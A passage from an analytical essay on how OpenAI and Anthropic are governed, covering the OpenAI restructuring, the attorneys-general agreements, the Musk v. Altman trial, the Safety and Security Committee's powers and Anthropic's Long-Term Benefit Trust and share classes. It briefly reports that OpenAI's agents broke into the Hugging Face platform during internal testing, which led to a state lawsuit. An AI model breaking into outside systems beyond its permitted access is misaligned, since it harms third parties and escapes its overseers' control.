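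Sutskever's reversal is some evidence for this view. He knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone and still signed the letter, so publishing the evidence might not have been enough. But by the time he signed, OpenAI was in danger of losing most of its staff. Even an employee who thought the board was right would have had little reason to stay if everyone else was leaving. An explanation on the first day, before people expected a mass departure, would have been more likely to divide the staff than the same one three days later.

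A board can sometimes remove a popular chief executive. The supermarket chain Market Basket had to take Arthur Demoulas back in 2014, but when a later board dismissed him, the dismissal lasted. OpenAI's directors had a harder task, because their engineers could move as a group to a rich company that wanted to hire them. Explaining their decision better would probably have improved the directors' chances, though they might still have failed.

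In the SRF interview, Toner said that hardly anyone controls the large AI companies. She wants them to disclose what they are doing, how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent auditors test their systems and check their claims. Neither measure depends on a board being able to remove a chief executive.

### The attorneys general and the restructuring

After Altman's return the nonprofit still controlled OpenAI on paper, but in December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners who opposed the plan. In January 2025 press reports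 valued its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which the campaigners estimated was 9 to 19 per cent of the company.

A nonprofit has no owners to object to a plan like this, and the public it serves is too large and scattered to supervise it. American law therefore makes state attorneys general responsible for seeing that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because the nonprofit is incorporated there, and California's because it operates there. Their authority over the business ran through the nonprofit, so they would lose most of it if the nonprofit gave up control of the company under the plan.

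In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later it answered the petition in its letter to Bonta. It said that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and could remove them at any time and for any reason, and that any change in the mission or any sale of the company would need the nonprofit's consent.

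Most of OpenAI's case for restructuring was about money. It argued that donations could never have paid for the computing power it needed, and that many potential investors had declined to invest in its unusual capped-profit structure. Those who did invest had made their funding conditional on the structure changing soon. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. OpenAI warned that if it fell behind, a few people and companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

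OpenAI did need the money, but its argument has no obvious limit. It used the same reasoning to justify creating the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and could use it again whenever investors dislike a restriction. In the letter, OpenAI also defended its 2019 structure by quoting a court brief supporting Musk, in which former employees called the nonprofit's control of the business a "fundamental safeguard" of the mission. That counts against the December 2024 plan, which would have removed the safeguard.

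OpenAI said that its board decided to keep the nonprofit in control after consulting civic leaders and holding discussions with both attorneys general. Musk was also suing at the time, which may have influenced the decision. But OpenAI's investors were waiting for a new structure, and the company could not safely complete one while two states might sue to stop it, so the attorneys general could bargain without first proving that the plan was unlawful.

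OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that these were set out in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware. The concessions included letting the nonprofit keep its power to appoint the company's directors and to halt the release of a model. The company also had to adopt the OpenAI Charter as the principles by which it carries out its mission. The charter is still not part of the company's certificate of incorporation, but the attorneys general could now take legal action if OpenAI disregards it.

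In 2025 the campaigners called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but still "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission. The nonprofit had lost direct control of how the business was run and its right to govern AGI. Because the dispute ended in an agreement, no judge ruled on whether a charity in OpenAI's position may give up these powers.

### Musk v. Altman

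Musk tried to get such a ruling. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that he gave OpenAI $38 million before leaving its board in 2018. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone accepts property on the terms that it be used for a charitable purpose, and they must then use it for that purpose. Musk also alleged that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had aided the breach. He asked the court to direct $150 billion to charity, remove Altman, and reverse the 2025 restructuring.

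In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring while the case went on. She wrote that the founders' emails were "highly suggestive" but that whether they had created a trust was a "toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. OpenAI tried to end the case before trial, but at a hearing in January 2026 she said that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

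The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk told the jury that it was "not OK to steal a charity". According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he presented the suit as a response to the same deceptive conduct that OpenAI's board had noticed when it dismissed Altman. According to Scripps News, OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk sued because he could not control it.

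There was evidence for OpenAI's second point. In early 2018 Musk asked for control of OpenAI, according to IBTimes Australia. He suggested owning most of a for-profit arm, or having Tesla, his car company, absorb the whole organisation. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused. This makes it harder to believe that Musk gave his money on the condition that OpenAI never became a business. It does not show that OpenAI kept to its mission, because Musk could have had selfish motives and still been right about what OpenAI did.

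On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. While they deliberated, the judge had already begun hearing evidence on remedies, including from an expert witness who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, according to Schrager in the *Daily Journal*. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed.

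According to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. He sued in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he only realized in 2023 how far OpenAI had changed. OpenAI, which had publicly announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, answered that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner.

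Time limits like these work better for a single act than for a gradual change. A company that moves away from its purpose in small, public steps may give a donor little reason to sue over the first one. By the time the direction is clear, the deadline for challenging the early steps, on which the later ones depend, may have passed.

The verdict form told jurors to stop if they found that the claims had been filed too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that follows the case into August 2026, notes that no court has approved OpenAI's conversion on its merits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes that the verdict left the company's governance structure in place, which mattered most to OpenAI in practice.

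Musk has said he will appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He normally can't do so until the district court has dealt with the whole case, and his competition-law claims are still pending. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By the time of Mondaq's account, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The judge has expressed doubts about the competition claims because AI companies compete so fiercely, and in July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the entire dispute. xAI has an appeal that has already reached the Ninth Circuit, but it comes from a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

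### Who can sue over a charity's purpose

State attorneys general have the clearest right to sue over a nonprofit's purpose. They don't have to show that they gave money or suffered a loss. But they can choose not to sue, and California's attorney general declined to join Musk's case when he sought the office's support. Musk complained in April 2025 that the office had misunderstood the claims he was bringing on the nonprofit's behalf, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

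A nonprofit can sue people who misuse its assets, but its board normally decides whether to do so. In many states, including California, a single director can also sue. That right is of little use to directors who have lost their seats, as most of those who dismissed Altman did.

Donors usually can't sue over how a charity uses an unconditional gift. They have a better chance if they can show that they attached enforceable conditions to the gift or created a trust. Musk argued this and got as far as a trial, but he had sued too late, and few donors could pay for a case of that size.

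Although OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, employees, users and members of the public generally can't sue to enforce the nonprofit's charitable purpose. They can petition an attorney general, as the campaigners did, or submit a brief in someone else's case, as OpenAI's former employees did. Stockholders with enough shares in the public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance their duties, but that right doesn't let them enforce the nonprofit's purpose. If the nonprofit's directors side with management and both attorneys general decline to act, there may be nobody left who can ask a court to enforce that purpose.

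## What can OpenAI's nonprofit stop?

Since the public can't sue over OpenAI's mission, much depends on the directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, now named the OpenAI Foundation. Their powers over OpenAI Group, which runs the business, come from the company's certificate of incorporation, contracts between the two organisations, and the terms on which two attorneys general allowed the October 2025 restructuring. Only some of these documents are public. The fullest public one is a memorandum of understanding with California, signed on behalf of the whole enterprise (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

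### The memorandum with California

Clause 2 gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and a power to remove them. Both powers come with a special kind of share, Class N common stock, and last as long as the Foundation holds it. In November 2025 the campaign group Not For Private Gain, which opposed the original plan, pointed out that the power to remove is "non-exclusive". Someone else may therefore be able to dismiss a director the Foundation wants to keep, but only the Foundation could appoint a replacement.

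Under clause 7, the company needs the Foundation's written consent to do any of the following:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the statement of its mission in its certificate
- sell its material assets, or agree to certain deals that count as a liquidation
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that carry a vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B stock
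- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder disproportionately.

These approval rights protect the Foundation's control of the company. None of them covers training a model, using it internally, releasing it or selling it.

Clause 8 requires the company's certificate to make directors consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The three-way balance that directors of a public benefit corporation normally strike therefore does not apply to those issues. The Foundation is itself a stockholder, so on a plain reading the rule excludes its financial interest too.

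The mission, however, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it doesn't mention safety. Fortune (2026) quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor, who expects this to make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. A director could also sincerely believe that a fast release serves humanity, because a slower OpenAI might leave AGI to companies with no charitable mission. OpenAI made that argument to California in 2025. Clause 8 forbids directors to release a risky model to make money, but it doesn't clearly forbid them to release one to keep OpenAI in the lead.

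The Foundation's most direct power over operational decisions belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. Clause 9 requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Under clause 11, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would allow it to go ahead. The committee can therefore stop the release of a model that has passed every test in OpenAI's safety framework, without having to show that anyone broke a rule.

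The committee's power before a release is less certain. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", which should include training and internal use, but clause 11 expressly allows it to halt only releases. Whether it can stop a training run depends on how the contract defines an action relating to safety and security, and OpenAI has not published the contract. Clause 9 describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but that practice isn't public either. This matters because unreleased models can do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during internal testing.

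Clause 13 could greatly help a committee of part-time directors, because it requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and access to research that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonably needed, the Foundation board's view prevails. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority applies here, since a committee that can halt a release but can't analyse the test results has to rely on the people it is supposed to check.

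Clause 10 bars the SSC's chair from sitting on the company's board but lets that person attend its meetings and see its papers. Clause 14 requires that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

Under other clauses, the company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware's statute requires. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Under clause 19, the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California.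 The notice gives him three weeks to go to court before the change takes effect, but no power to veto it. The 21 days don't begin until he has all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The attorney general's promise not to object depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, and he reserved all his rights. He may therefore be able to challenge the restructuring itself if he finds that OpenAI misled him.

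### What Delaware added

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reached her own terms with OpenAI after a review that lasted more than a year. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help with it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises the terms. Most match California's, but a few differences could matter in a dispute.

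California's memorandum obliges the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, which it describes as the principles the company will use. Delaware lists using those principles as a separate commitment, which would give Jennings a firmer basis for a complaint that OpenAI had ignored them. California's rule on separate directors refers to one "current" director besides the SSC's chair, while Delaware asks for at least two directors, including the chair, who do not sit on the company's board. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

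Jennings' office describes the attorney general as the legal representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Each state has its own agreement with OpenAI, so OpenAI would need both states to relax any term that appears in both agreements.

### How the committee has used its powers

The best available evidence of the SSC's work is the testimony of its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, he said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. He also said that its questions, or its requests for more data before a final review, had led to delays many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

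Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee's power is real, although he was describing his own committee. He didn't identify the models or explain the committee's reasons. The two formal requests may date from before the restructuring, since the committee already had its authority in 2024. The delays caused by questions may matter more than the formal ones. If a release has to wait for the committee's review, members can temporarily block it by asking for more data, without having to accuse anyone of recklessness.

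A count of two formal requests doesn't by itself show whether the committee is too timid, because a management that expects objections will hold back the models most likely to provoke them. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". If management made that choice unprompted, there was no release for the committee to halt.

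Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helps to run Not For Private Gain, doubts that the committee's members would stand up to management over something very valuable. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with him, summarises his worry that they may lack the "intestinal fortitude" to resist commercial pressure from the company and investors such as Microsoft. The committee then had four members: Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman. The public record doesn't show whether Whitmer is right, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much money was at stake in the delayed models.

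### Directors on both boards

All of those members except Kolter also sat on the company's board. At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on both boards. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the overlap exists "to avoid fragmented governance" and to help the mission and commercial success advance together.

Having the same directors on both boards has some advantages. Directors who attend the company's meetings will know far more about it than separate trustees would, and they don't have to rely on management's summaries. Two boards with different aims could also deadlock or issue conflicting instructions. But an overseer with the same members as the body it oversees provides little independent judgement. To use its power to remove the company's directors, the Foundation's board would mostly have to remove its own members from their seats on the company's board. Transformer's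 *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that these directors largely defer to Sam Altman, the chief executive.

OpenAI said in *Our structure* that an existing Foundation director would move to serving only on the Foundation's board. Instead, on 9 September 2026, the Foundation appointed someone new, Paul Christiano. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and he then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The Foundation announced that he would join the SSC and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI.

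In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He puts the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, though he stresses that these are subjective estimates. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he says his decision is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

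*OpenAI Report Card*, a set of grades that critics published in October 2026, calls the appointment a public relations move that came only weeks before the deadline in clause 14. Whatever the motive, Christiano's expertise is useful because he understands the test results better than most corporate directors could. The overlap between the two boards is a more serious problem. Nine of the Foundation's 11 current directors also sit on the company's board. If the SSC's earlier members have all stayed, it has five members, three of whom sit on both boards. Christiano and Kolter would need the support of at least one of those three to win a vote. Outsiders can also verify very little of what the committee does, although Christiano asks the world to judge OpenAI by its "externally verifiable behavior and results".

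### Broken terms and weak ones

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report found no public evidence that anyone on the Foundation's staff works on overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so his words are limited evidence, but they fit badly with a structure in which the Foundation has the final say on safety.

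*OpenAI Report Card* reads the memorandum as requiring the Foundation to staff the SSC properly, but Clause 13 only obliges the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably requires. If the Foundation's directors never asked for analysts, the company has broken no promise and the directors are at fault. The Foundation isn't short of money. *Not For Private Gain* values the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion.

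The campaigners also complain that OpenAI hasn't explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. They want to know, for example, whether the SSC reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. Under a narrow definition, the committee would have no right of approval over such a contract, and directors could consider stockholders' returns when they approve it.

Their remaining complaint is that directors have divided loyalties. By their count, six of the ten directors before Christiano's arrival had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares. An AI chipmaker benefits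 when its customers train and run more models, and D'Angelo sat on the committee that may have to tell OpenAI to slow down. Clause 15 requires a majority of independent directors but lets the company's board decide who is independent, so OpenAI can satisfy it while most of its directors have such ties.

Some of these complaints are about terms that OpenAI has met but critics think are too weak, and others are about terms that outsiders can't check. The table sorts the main complaints using the public record up to early December 2026.

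| Term | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints the company's directors (2) | It still held its Class N stock in September | Met |
| Directors judge safety by the mission alone (8) | The rule is in the certificate; how directors apply it is not public | Unknown |
| SSC has a contractual approval right (9) | OpenAI has not published the contract | Unknown |
| SSC can delay or halt a release (11) | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays through questions | Met |
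| Company supplies what the Foundation needs (13) | No sign of oversight staff, and no record of what the Foundation asked for | Unknown |
| A second Foundation-only director within a year (14) | Christiano joined in September 2026 | Met, but critics find it weak |
| Majority of independent directors (15) | Altman is the only manager on the board; several others have business ties to OpenAI | Met on the company's own judgement; critics dispute it |
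| Public report at least once a year (17) | No sign of one | Probably broken |

The missing clause 17 report comes closest to a clear breach. Not For Private Gain found no report by early September, and there was still no sign of one three months later, after the restructuring's first anniversary on 28 October. OpenAI could answer that the clause sets no date and that a first report might cover a full calendar year. The delay is easy to correct, but the report would be the public's best chance to learn whether the other terms are working.

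Not For Private Gain also rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, mainly because of the Hugging Face incident. That rating goes further than the evidence supports, because directors can ignore profit entirely and still misjudge a risk or never hear of it. Showing a breach would require minutes, messages or testimony showing that directors considered what a safety measure would cost stockholders.

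California may obtain documents of that kind. When Rob Bonta, its attorney general, accepted the restructuring, he said the concessions he had secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and now blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, though clause 18 entitled it to timely information about the company's operations.

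An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published independent reports and dealt constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as well as the company, so the state is treating the nonprofit as responsible for how the business tests its models. It also quotes Christiano's sentence about a "meaningful risk", which it attributes to "current and former employees", although he was by then a director of one of the defendants. The state is suing under unfair-competition and nuisance law and could win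 without proving a breach of the memorandum, so the case may not settle what the memorandum's terms mean.

### What a stock-market listing would change

In June 2026 OpenAI filed paperwork for a listing, and it now plans to go public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, which depends on its Class N stock, not the size of its stake. Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have cut that stake from 26 to about 22 per cent, but the Foundation still appoints every director. The campaigners want OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract would both remain in force after a listing.

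Stockholders would find it much easier to sue over how directors balance their duties, because the stake they need would fall from about $25 billion, at the company's recent valuation of $1.25 trillion, to $2 million. But clause 8 would make it harder for investors to challenge a halted release, because it requires directors to ignore stockholders' returns on safety issues. The directors would want to call the delay a safety decision, the investors would deny it, and a court might have to decide what counts as a safety issue, which OpenAI has not defined.

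Commercial pressure would probably grow too. A share price would provide a daily estimate of what a delay costs, and employees could see their savings fall after an announcement. The Foundation would face this pressure too, because it holds a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. On the other hand, new investors would want to know who can stop the company from selling its products, so OpenAI might have to describe the SSC's powers in more detail than it has.

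The Foundation's board could also give up its control, because clause 2 leaves it free to relinquish the Class N stock. If investors offered a much higher price for a company without a nonprofit in charge, nine of the 11 people deciding whether to accept would also be directors of the company that would receive the money. Attorney General Bonta would probably get 21 days' notice, because giving up the stock would change who controls the company, and he could ask a court to block the move. In a letter published by the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked him to examine whether the Foundation's governance guards against such conflicts, and to commission an independent valuation of its assets before any listing.

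### The promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Keeping this promise would hurt the company far more than delaying a release. The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but Not For Private Gain found little public indication of how the company now regards it.

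To keep that promise, OpenAI's leaders would first have to accept that a rival was ahead, which they may never do. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman predicted in August 2026 that OpenAI itself would reach AGI, in a system for internal use, by the end of that year. The leaders would also have to judge the rival's values and safety practices good enough, despite having strong commercial reasons to find fault with them.

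Stopping would presumably mean ending OpenAI's largest training runs, and perhaps withdrawing products that compete with the rival's. Assisting could mean lending researchers and computing power or handing over models. Such a large transfer might count as a sale of material assets, which needs the Foundation's consent under clause 7. An agreement between two leading companies not to compete could also break antitrust law. The rival might not want the help.

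The company's board would normally decide whether to stand down for a rival, and its duties would again depend on the scope of "safety and security". If standing down counts as a safety issue, directors must ignore the cost to stockholders. If it doesn't, they must weigh a loss of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars against the mission, and a court would almost certainly accept a refusal to stand down. Delaware's attorney general could argue that OpenAI had committed itself to use the Charter's principles, but she would then have to persuade a judge that a particular rival was close enough to AGI, and careful enough, for the promise to stand down to apply.

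OpenAI's leaders now talk more about limits that every developer would share. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay they wrote for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, in which they said OpenAI would prefer not to build superintelligence if it meant people losing control of their future. They said the company had paused training of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and they called for common standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Such standards would let OpenAI keep its competitive position while everyone slowed down, but they need its rivals' agreement. The Charter would require OpenAI to give up that position, which it could do without its rivals agreeing to anything.

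## Who controls Anthropic's board?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, and its seven co-founders have enough votes to choose the other three. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on these terms on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At OpenAI, by contrast, the nonprofit appoints every director of the company it controls.

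The trust dates from 2023, but the founders got their special votes only when the company listed its shares. Whether the trustees could win a serious dispute with the founders depends on which directors each side elects and who can change the rules.

### A trust without beneficiaries

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents included an early version of the trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design.

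Trustees normally manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT is a purpose trust, so its trustees instead serve an aim, which is the same as the company's. They must ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects, as Morley and colleagues explain, so even the trustees have to give some weight to profit.

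The trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for breaching their duties, so someone else has to enforce them. The trust agreement gives the right to enforce them to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough, but not to the public. State attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because they supervise charities, but they probably have no comparable power over a purpose trust like this one.

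Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson ran nonprofits, and Shah chairs the trust. The others were Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after considering the views of Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does the job badly, but they also mean that a trustee who often disagrees with the others needs their votes every year to stay.

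Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a government post, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post updated as news came in. The trust was slow to replace them. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar later became a trustee. When Anthropic announced his appointment, Shah said the trust needed leaders who understood AI's role in competition between nations.

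### From one seat to four

The trust could at first elect one of five directors. That rose to two in July 2024 and three in November 2024. The right to elect a third was due eight months after the board found that the company had raised $6 billion, or by May 2027 at the latest. The company raised the money well before that deadline.

The trustees took longer to use these rights. They had planned to elect their first director in September 2023, but the company announced their choice, Jay Kreps, only in May 2024, as AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* points out. A year later they added Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Directors elected by the trust first formed a majority in April 2026, as Infobae's *Los fundadores de Anthropic piden quedarse con el 50% del voto* (2026) reports.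 By then the trust had been entitled to a majority for about 17 months. Good directors are hard to find, and the trustees may have seen no urgency, since they would presumably have hurried if they had expected a fight with management.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock.

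| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; together 49.9 per cent of general votes | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the co-founders own (one share) | 50.1 per cent of general votes | None |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes four directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
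| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

General votes cover matters put to stockholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The Class F share always carries about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 that Class A holders have, so issuing more shares to the public never dilutes the founders' control.

Each of the seven founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has one vote on how to use the Class F share. On most matters, any four of them can therefore direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders do not reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally split the same way as the Class A holders' votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus.

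The founders' control can also lapse. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A holders would then elect the three directors, while the trust would still elect its four. KSL reports that the board would also switch to staggered three-year terms, which would make it slower for outside investors to take over those three seats.

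Class N shares give Anthropic's suppliers no vote. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and other technology companies bought $26 billion of these shares alongside the listing, according to *Anthropic-IPO*, a German report on the first day's trading. But Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing. Its suppliers can therefore put pressure on it without a vote, in the way the Harvard Law Review's chapter on amoral drift describes.

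### The seven seats

In 2023 Anthropic gave its later investors their own board seat. In the listed company, the general vote decides all three seats outside the trust's control, and the founders win that vote if they agree with one another. Infobae described the plan as raising the founders' seats from two to three. Formally, the influence over the board that the founders have gained came mainly from the investors, since the trust still elects a majority.

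That majority is narrow. If the three other directors vote together, the trust's four must all agree to outvote them. Kreps left in May 2026, and one of the seven seats was still vacant in September. With only three of its directors on a board of six, the trust could block a proposal by a tie but could not pass one without another director's vote.

The founders also influence board nominations. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee. Its audit and compensation committees have only independent directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

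A right to be consulted about candidates would weaken the trust only slightly, but letting this committee refuse consent would weaken it much more. That holds even if consent were needed only for the seventh director, because a founder could then help to keep the trust at three seats. The registration statement's cover describes the trust as "generally" having authority to elect and remove its directors, so there are exceptions, and an exception for a single seat could decide who has the majority.

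### Replacing the chief executive

Suppose the trustees lose confidence in Dario Amodei after a dispute over a dangerous model, but all seven founders want him to stay.

An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to TheWrap in 2023 that the trustees cannot dismiss him themselves (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), so the decision would go to the directors.

If the board were full, the two Amodeis and the third director chosen by the founders would probably vote against dismissing Dario Amodei. All four of the trust's directors would then have to vote for dismissal to remove him. Even if he abstained because the vote concerned his own job, one trust director voting against dismissal would produce a three-to-three tie, and he would stay.

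The trust could then remove the doubting director and elect someone else. It holds the only Class T share, so the founders' 50.1 per cent does not count in this election. This is the trust's strongest power, but it does not guarantee the result, because a new director owes duties to the company and its stockholders and would have to judge the case on its merits. If the new director had promised the trustees a vote before taking the seat, the founders would have grounds to sue.

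The founders might be unable to stop the dismissal, but they could make the company very hard to run afterwards. Amodei would lose his job but could keep his seat on the board, because the trust can remove only the directors in its own class and the founders would vote to keep him. His successor would face a board that included him and was chaired by his sister, unless the directors replaced her. The founders could also defeat anything the new chief executive had to put to a general stockholder vote, such as a merger.

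Anthropic's founders and other staff could also leave. After Sam Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen to Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the dismissal to a structure in which OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase stockholders' profits. This is doubtful because ordinary boards dismiss chief executives too, as Market Basket's did. Altman came back because his staff were ready to follow him elsewhere, and nothing in Anthropic's share structure would stop its engineers from doing the same. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis there. Her judgement seems better than Israel's. Anthropic's founders hold several of its most senior jobs, so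 their departure together might do more damage than losing Altman would have done to OpenAI.

### Changing or ending the trust

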